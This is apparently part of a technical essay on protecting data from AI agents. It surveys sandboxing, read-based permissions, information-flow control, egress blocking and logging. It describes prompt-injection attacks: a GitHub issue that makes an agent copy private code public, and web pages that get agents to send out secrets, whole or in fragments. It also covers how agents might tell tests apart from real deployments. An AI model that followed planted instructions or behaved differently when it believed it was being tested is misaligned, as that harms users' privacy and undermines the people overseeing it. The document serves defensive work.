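Containers limit what programs can see, whichever tool makes the call. Linux can give a group of programs its own view of a resource, called a namespace. In a container with its own process namespace, the process list contains only the container's programs, so an agent inside would not see the finance director open the Larkfield board paper outside the container.

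A container with a separate network view has its own addresses, routes and connections, so an agent in a container on the bank's build server would not see the host's connection to the database. It might still learn the bank's name, because Docker normally copies the host's DNS search domains into each container.

Separation is weakest for clocks. Containers share the host's date and time. Since 2020, Linux has been able to give a container its own uptime, but common container software doesn't do so by default. Even when it does, a program can still read the processor's counter directly. A virtual machine has its own operating system and therefore its own uptime, but it usually needs more memory and takes longer to start.

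### Apple's rule on stated reasons

Apple leaves certain readings exact but restricts what apps may do with them. Arghire's *Apple Lists APIs That Developers Can Only Use for Good Reason* reports that the restrictions cover file timestamps, boot time, available disk space, active keyboards and stored user settings. An app could combine these into a fingerprint, which Apple forbids even if the user has agreed to tracking. Apple's *Describing use of required reason API* states that since 1 May 2024, the company has not accepted apps that use these functions without declaring an approved reason.

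Mysk's *Does Apple's Required Reason API Thwart Device Fingerprinting?* (2024), a post on a security research blog, tested five popular apps soon after the rule took effect. Facebook, Chrome, Instagram, Spotify and Threads had declared that they read the device's uptime to measure the time between events in the app. Apple lets apps that declare this reason send out the elapsed time but not the uptime, yet all five sent the uptime.

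Chrome and Spotify sent the current time along with the device's uptime, so the recipient could work out the boot time. The traffic doesn't show what the companies used the readings for, but sending them broke the declared terms whatever the purpose.

Mysk concluded that Apple had no mechanism to enforce the declarations. Apple's current documentation still describes a check for missing reasons but no check on whether apps keep to the reasons they give. More recent evidence suggests that false declarations still get through. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) examined 84 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset that came with a privacy declaration, and found that 23 declared no tracking but sent data to known tracking domains. The tracking statement is a different part of the declaration from the one the uptime rule covers.

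Asking an agent for a reason would probably work even less well, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any call. A stated reason is more useful if it determines what the tool returns. The five apps' stated reason was that they needed elapsed time, and a function that returned only elapsed time would have given them no uptime to send.

### Sparse environments and realistic ones

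Reducing what tools return can make an environment look like a test. A bare "online" from the network tool, a clock without hours and an empty home folder are unusual on a computer that somebody uses every day. Like the missing AI software that Sui and colleagues noticed, they can reveal that the environment is a sandbox. Even a removal made for a good reason, such as deleting a benchmark's version history, can look odd to an agent that expects a project to have one.

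An operator often controls both an agent's tests and its real deployments, so it can make them look alike, whereas malware analysts can't make everyone else's computers look like sandboxes. Suppose one session in ten is a test. If 90% of tests but only 10% of real sessions use the reduced clock, an agent that sees it should raise its estimated probability of being in a test from 10% to 50%. If 90% of both use it, the estimate should stay at 10%. Using the same reduced tools in both settings therefore protects information without revealing the test, provided that the agent can still do its real work with them.

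This is harder for an agent on a developer's laptop, which contains years of real files. A convincing test needs similar files, but copying a real person's files would expose their data to everyone who handles the test. Invented files avoid this problem, but their dates, names and contents must be consistent across files.

Sparse environments can also mislead an agent during real work. An agent that mistakes a customer database for test data might delete records it would otherwise keep. An operator can reduce this risk by telling the agent that the data is real and that the tools deliberately return limited information. However, an agent that has seen false values may have less reason to believe the operator.

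## Restricting calls, tracking data and blocking outgoing traffic

An operator who has trimmed what each tool returns still has to decide which calls the agent may make, and in what order. The default tool rules for GitLab's agents, a beta feature, always allow reads and always require a person's approval for writes and deletions. Suppose an operator applies similar rules to an agent on the company's shared drive and counts a web search as a read. The agent can then list the Heron folder and search the web for Larkfield without approval, which discloses the takeover target. The search is risky only because the agent has already seen the folder, and a rule applied to each call separately can't account for that.

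### Permissions that depend on earlier reads

The software that runs an agent can record what the agent has read and tighten its permissions accordingly. Model Context Protocol gives the example of blocking tools that interact with outside systems in any session that has accessed private data. The table below extends this idea to untrusted text, such as a web page that may contain planted instructions.

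| What the agent has read in this session | Open another private folder | Search the web |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing private or untrusted | Allow | Allow |
| A private folder | Allow | Ask the user |
| An untrusted web page | Ask the user | Allow |
| Both | Ask the user | Refuse |

These rules interfere most with tasks that need both kinds of source. The research agents that Gurung and colleagues studied alternated between company files and web searches, so they would reach the last row within a few steps.

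For many other tasks, tracking what an agent has read reduces the number of approvals. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts approvals on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. It compares its agent, PRUDENTIA, with FIDES, an earlier system that hides untrusted text from the planning model until the model requests it. The table gives results for OpenAI's o3-mini.

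| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only if an action breaks a rule about what the agent has read | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA takes the rules into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to confirm that a text can be trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can confirm the email once instead of approving ten actions. With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

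Kolluri and colleagues designed their rules to stop planted instructions, and the rules protect less well against honest mistakes. The rules allow a message to go out if its recipients are entitled to the data, or if the agent has read only trusted text. An agent that had read only the company's own files could therefore still send Larkfield's name to a stranger. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes such defences as aiming to keep untrusted data from influencing sensitive actions, which is a different goal from preventing accidental disclosure.

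### Proposed labels for MCP tools

Rules like these depend on knowing which tools read private data, and the four existing hints in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) don't provide that information. Engineers at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed labels for trust and sensitivity, based on gaps they found while running MCP in production. Other proposals would add single hints, such as secretHint. A group with members from several large companies is reviewing the proposals together, but it can only make recommendations. MCP's charter for the group, dated 20 April 2026, lists the trust and sensitivity proposal as a draft.

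Like the existing hints, an adopted label would only be a claim by the tool's author. It would have no effect unless the software that runs the agent reads it and restricts something. Even an honest author may not know what is sensitive, since whoever wrote the directory lister can't know whether it will list holiday photos or the Heron folder. The group is considering whether individual results should carry labels too, which would help in this case. The project itself recommends network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

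Showing the model a warning label does not replace these controls. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) tested agents that could complete their task only by calling a malicious tool with such a label. Over 60 runs each, one model never called the tool, another called it 3 times, and a third called it every time, although the third used another method to keep the data from leaving. Sensitive information still leaked locally in 137 of the 180 runs, for instance because the agent went looking for it after reading the tool's code.

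### Information-flow control in one example

Information-flow control attaches a label to data and passes the label on to anything derived from that data. One useful kind of label, which Kolluri and colleagues used in their experiments, lists the people who may read the data. Text derived from two sources may go only to people who may read both:

readers of the new text = readers of source 1 ∩ readers of source 2

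Suppose M. Osei, who works on the Larkfield deal, asks an agent to tell an outside IT contractor which folders to archive.

| Step | Data | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The clock returns the date | 7 October 2026 | Anyone |
| The file tool lists Heron | File names, sizes, dates and owners | The deal team |
| The agent drafts an email | "Archive Heron after the Larkfield announcement in 12 days" | The deal team |
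| The agent tries to send it to the contractor | The same email | The gateway refuses, because the contractor is not on the deal team |

The gateway is software that every tool call must pass through. It compares the recipient with the label without needing to understand the email, so rewording the draft wouldn't get it through. The gateway would allow the same email to the finance director. To prevent the leak in the opening example, it must also treat web search queries as outgoing messages, even if the search tool has a read-only hint.

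An agent can also leak information through its decisions. If it reads the Heron listing and then sends the contractor only the word "wait", the message contains no protected text but still depends on the listing. *SPA* (2026) handles this by giving each step the label of the context in which it runs, as well as the labels of its inputs.

### SAMOS and the GitHub attack

Labelling every file takes a lot of work. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents SAMOS, which labels tools instead. Each tool has a high or low confidentiality label for what it reads and another for where it writes. A gateway checks every call and keeps a single label for the whole session.

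The thesis applies SAMOS to a known attack on GitHub's MCP server. A user asks an agent to deal with the issues (bug reports and requests) in a public project. An attacker has posted an issue containing instructions to read all of the project author's projects and publish personal information about them. Without protection, the agent reads a private project and copies its contents into the public one.

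With SAMOS, reading the public issues marks the session as low-confidentiality. If the agent tries to open the private project, the gateway blocks the high-confidentiality read, so the private text never reaches the agent. This is stricter than the rule in the Heron example, which would have allowed the read and stopped only the publication. It would also block a developer who wanted to fix a public bug with code from a private project. For work that combines public and private material, Ntousakis suggests that an agent in a confidential session could start a second agent, with its own session, to fetch the public material.

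Labeling tools also works poorly for GitHub's server, because the same tool reads both public and private projects. Either the tool must report which kind it has opened, or its developers must split it in two. Someone also has to write the labels by hand. Ntousakis claims that SAMOS blocks the attack and preserves the server's functions, but gives no figures for how many attacks it would stop or how many ordinary tasks it would break.

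### FlowSeal

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) measured the security and usefulness of FlowSeal, a system that protects a personal agent from outsiders who ask it for someone's private information, such as a medical diagnosis.

Several earlier defences instruct the model to check for consent whenever it receives a request for information. The researchers got around them with requests that look like ordinary work. In one attack, the outsider gives the agent a mix of true and false records and asks it to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing sensitive, but the outsider can tell which records are true from the ones that remain.

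FlowSeal labels private records with their owner, and code outside the model checks every attempt to write or share. The code lets messages to approved recipients through and blocks those to known bad ones. For other recipients, a second language model, which has no access to the conversation, compares the message with the protected records the agent may have used and returns either "safe" or "blocked".

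| Defence | Leaked when asked to fill in a shared page | Leaked when asked to clean up records | Leaked when request and reply used separate channels | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple consent instructions | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% |
| Detailed consent procedure | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% |

The 72.4% figure understates how restrictive FlowSeal is, because the harmless tasks didn't require protected information. In a separate test where the owner was willing to share the information if asked, agents with FlowSeal disclosed it in 32.7% of cases, mainly because they asked for consent less often. Under the other defences tested, agents disclosed it in 61.0% to 85.6% of cases.

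The results also depend heavily on the second model. When the researchers made it block every message to an unknown recipient, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When they made it approve everything, leakage on the shared-page attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. The SAMOS gateway only compares labels, so it doesn't rely on a model's judgement, but it can't let a harmless message out of a session that has read something private. FlowSeal can let such a message out, but its checker may miss private information that has been paraphrased. Shim and colleagues also warn that someone could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless.

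### Which label a conclusion should carry

In ordinary software, it is often possible to trace which inputs produced which output. A language model mixes everything in its working text, so it is hard to tell which parts influenced a given sentence, and the safe assumption is that all of them did. If the agent in the example wrote "the printer is out of paper" after listing Heron, the gateway would let only the deal team read it. In a long session, almost everything the agent writes may end up with the strictest label.

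*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the paper that introduced FIDES, calls this rule sound but possibly too strict. It mentions a looser method that finds the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from only those. In the printer example, the new answer would not draw on Heron, so it could go to anyone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. An operator would then have to decide how much to allow.

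A label can also be too permissive. In the expense-report case from Qiao and colleagues, an agent infers that an employee is looking for a job and tells the manager. If only the employee may read their search history, the intersection rule prevents the manager from reading the conclusion, because the agent drew on that history. But if the manager may read the bank statement, calendar, contacts and search history, the rule also allows the manager to read the conclusion, however sensitive it is.

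So information-flow control prevents this kind of inference only if at least one piece has a strict enough label, or if someone has written a rule for the combination. The operator could give every piece a strict label, but the agent might then be unable to send the expense report. Training a model to withhold such conclusions, as TOP-Align does, doesn't require labels but is much less reliable.

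### Blocking outgoing traffic

Egress controls limit where data can go, whatever its label. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a web page could make an agent send out a secret. The user asked the agent to summarise a page, and the software automatically loaded the page's text and description into the agent's context, which also held a secret. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside address.

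The researchers varied where the instruction appeared, whether the page loaded directly or through redirects, and whether the agent was to send the secret whole or in four fragments. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1% (the abstract gives about 0.89). In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless, so checking the answer would not have revealed them. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server.

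Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to notice. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time when the agent sent the secret whole and 77% when it sent fragments. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 96.7% of runs with a whole secret and 26.3% of runs with fragments. The figure for the first three fragments is 15.8%. Under the paper's definition, it cannot be lower than the figure for the first request, so the fragment measurements should be treated with some caution.

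A separate test of 270 runs compared defences against the simplest form of the attack.

| Defence | Agent tried to send the secret | Secret got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web pages | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of allowed sites | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
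| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

Network controls are preferable to prompt-level defences, which rely on persuading the model, because a list of allowed sites works even if the model obeys the attacker. However, their perfect scores are little evidence that they would stop a determined attacker, since the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's site that was clearly not on the list. The results for the two content filters are also hard to interpret, because the filters inspect requests that the model has already written and so shouldn't affect how often it tries to send data out. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when the filter is on, but they don't explain how the model would know that it is on.

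The agent used a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with minimal instructions and the secret in plain view. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but tested none. There is some evidence against this. According to Shim and colleagues, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails against planted instructions one-sixth as often as a model from four months earlier.

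#### NVIDIA's guidance

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* divides controls for coding agents into mandatory and recommended. The mandatory controls block connections to unapproved sites, changes to files outside the project, and changes to the agent's own settings. Blocking reads outside the project is only recommended. This division makes sense for preventing theft and takeover, but an agent restricted only by the mandatory controls can still read the whole disk.

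NVIDIA recommends keeping access keys out of the agent's reach. For example, software outside the sandbox could add a key to a request after the agent sends it. An agent that never holds the key can't be tricked into revealing it, although it may still be tricked into using it.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because software that checks tool calls can't monitor what a program does once it is running. Gateways such as SAMOS have the same weakness. If a tool runs code, that code can open a file and contact a website without making another tool call.

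The guidance also advises sending name lookups only to trusted resolvers. But a resolver may pass the name on to an attacker's server, as the AgentCore case showed, so the resolver must also refuse names that aren't on an approved list.

#### Lists of allowed sites

A long list of allowed sites weakens the protection. GitLab offers customers a ready-made list of more than 100 software development sites, which is off by default. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* warns that these sites could be used to take data out. The list includes GitHub and Amazon's storage service, where anyone can open an account. The Nx malware posted stolen credentials on GitHub, so a list that allowed GitHub would not have stopped it.

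#### When the sandbox fails to start

A network rule works only if the software that enforces it is running. GitLab's sandbox needs a particular program in the agent's environment and permission from the operating system to isolate the job. If either is missing, the agent still runs by default and can reach any site that its machine can reach. The only sign is a warning in the job's log.

GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail instead. Administrators can impose it on every project, but then work stops whenever the sandbox breaks. The setting doesn't guarantee isolation, because the check only looks for a program with the right name, and a project's own environment can supply any program under that name. GitLab therefore also suggests limiting traffic with a firewall on the machine that runs the job. I would treat the firewall as necessary, because it runs outside the job and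 keeps working when the sandbox doesn't.

### Logs and alerts

Directory listing is hard to prevent, as MITRE ATT&CK notes, and so are clock reads and network checks. An operator can still log these calls and look for suspicious patterns, but agents make them constantly.

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, five of which leak data. The rates below are invented.

| Alert when an agent | Leaks caught | False alarms a day |
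|---|---|---|
| Lists a directory and then contacts any website | 4 of 5 | About 2,000 (20% of ordinary sessions) |
| Lists a directory unrelated to its task and then contacts a site new to the operator | 3 of 5 | About 10 (0.1% of ordinary sessions) |

The second alert misses one more leak than the first, but a person could investigate its 13 cases. It works better because it is based on the purpose of the listing as well as the sequence of calls. The log has to include the user's request so that the purpose can be judged. For example, listing the personnel folder is normal if the user asked about holiday allowances but odd if they asked for a bug fix.

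The number of requests also matters, because one name lookup is routine, but 40 lookups of different names under the same unfamiliar domain may be carrying pieces of a file. Lan and colleagues recommend analysing requests together and limiting how many a session can make. A limit also reduces how much data can leak before anyone reads the alert.

The log must record tool calls and destinations as well as final answers, because most of the successful attacks in the study could not be detected from the final answer. But a complete log of what the tools return would collect the operator's private data in one place. Recording labels, file locations and destinations without file contents reduces this risk, although a name like "Larkfield valuation" is sensitive by itself.

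### Matching defences to harms

The table shows how these defences, and the smaller return values described earlier, apply to the three harms introduced at the beginning: an agent learns something it shouldn't, discloses it by accident, or does either because an outsider steered it.

| Defence | Agent learns too much | Accidental disclosure | Steering by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller returns and path limits | Prevents it for whatever they remove | Leaves less to disclose | Leaves less to steal |
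| Permissions based on earlier reads | Can block private reads after untrusted text | Can block outgoing calls after private reads | Limits what a hijacked agent can do |
| Information-flow control | Usually allows the read | Blocks labelled data from the wrong recipients | Does the same, if the labels are right |
| Egress control | No effect | Blocks unapproved destinations | Blocks unapproved destinations |
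| Logs and alerts | Can reveal unusual reads | Usually detect it afterwards | Usually detect it afterwards |

To prevent theft by an outsider, I would start by blocking outgoing traffic, because that works even when the model has been fooled and nobody has labelled the data. It doesn't help when an agent works out from a clock and a few file dates that it is in a test, because the agent can change its behaviour without sending anything. In that case, the operator has to change what the tools return.
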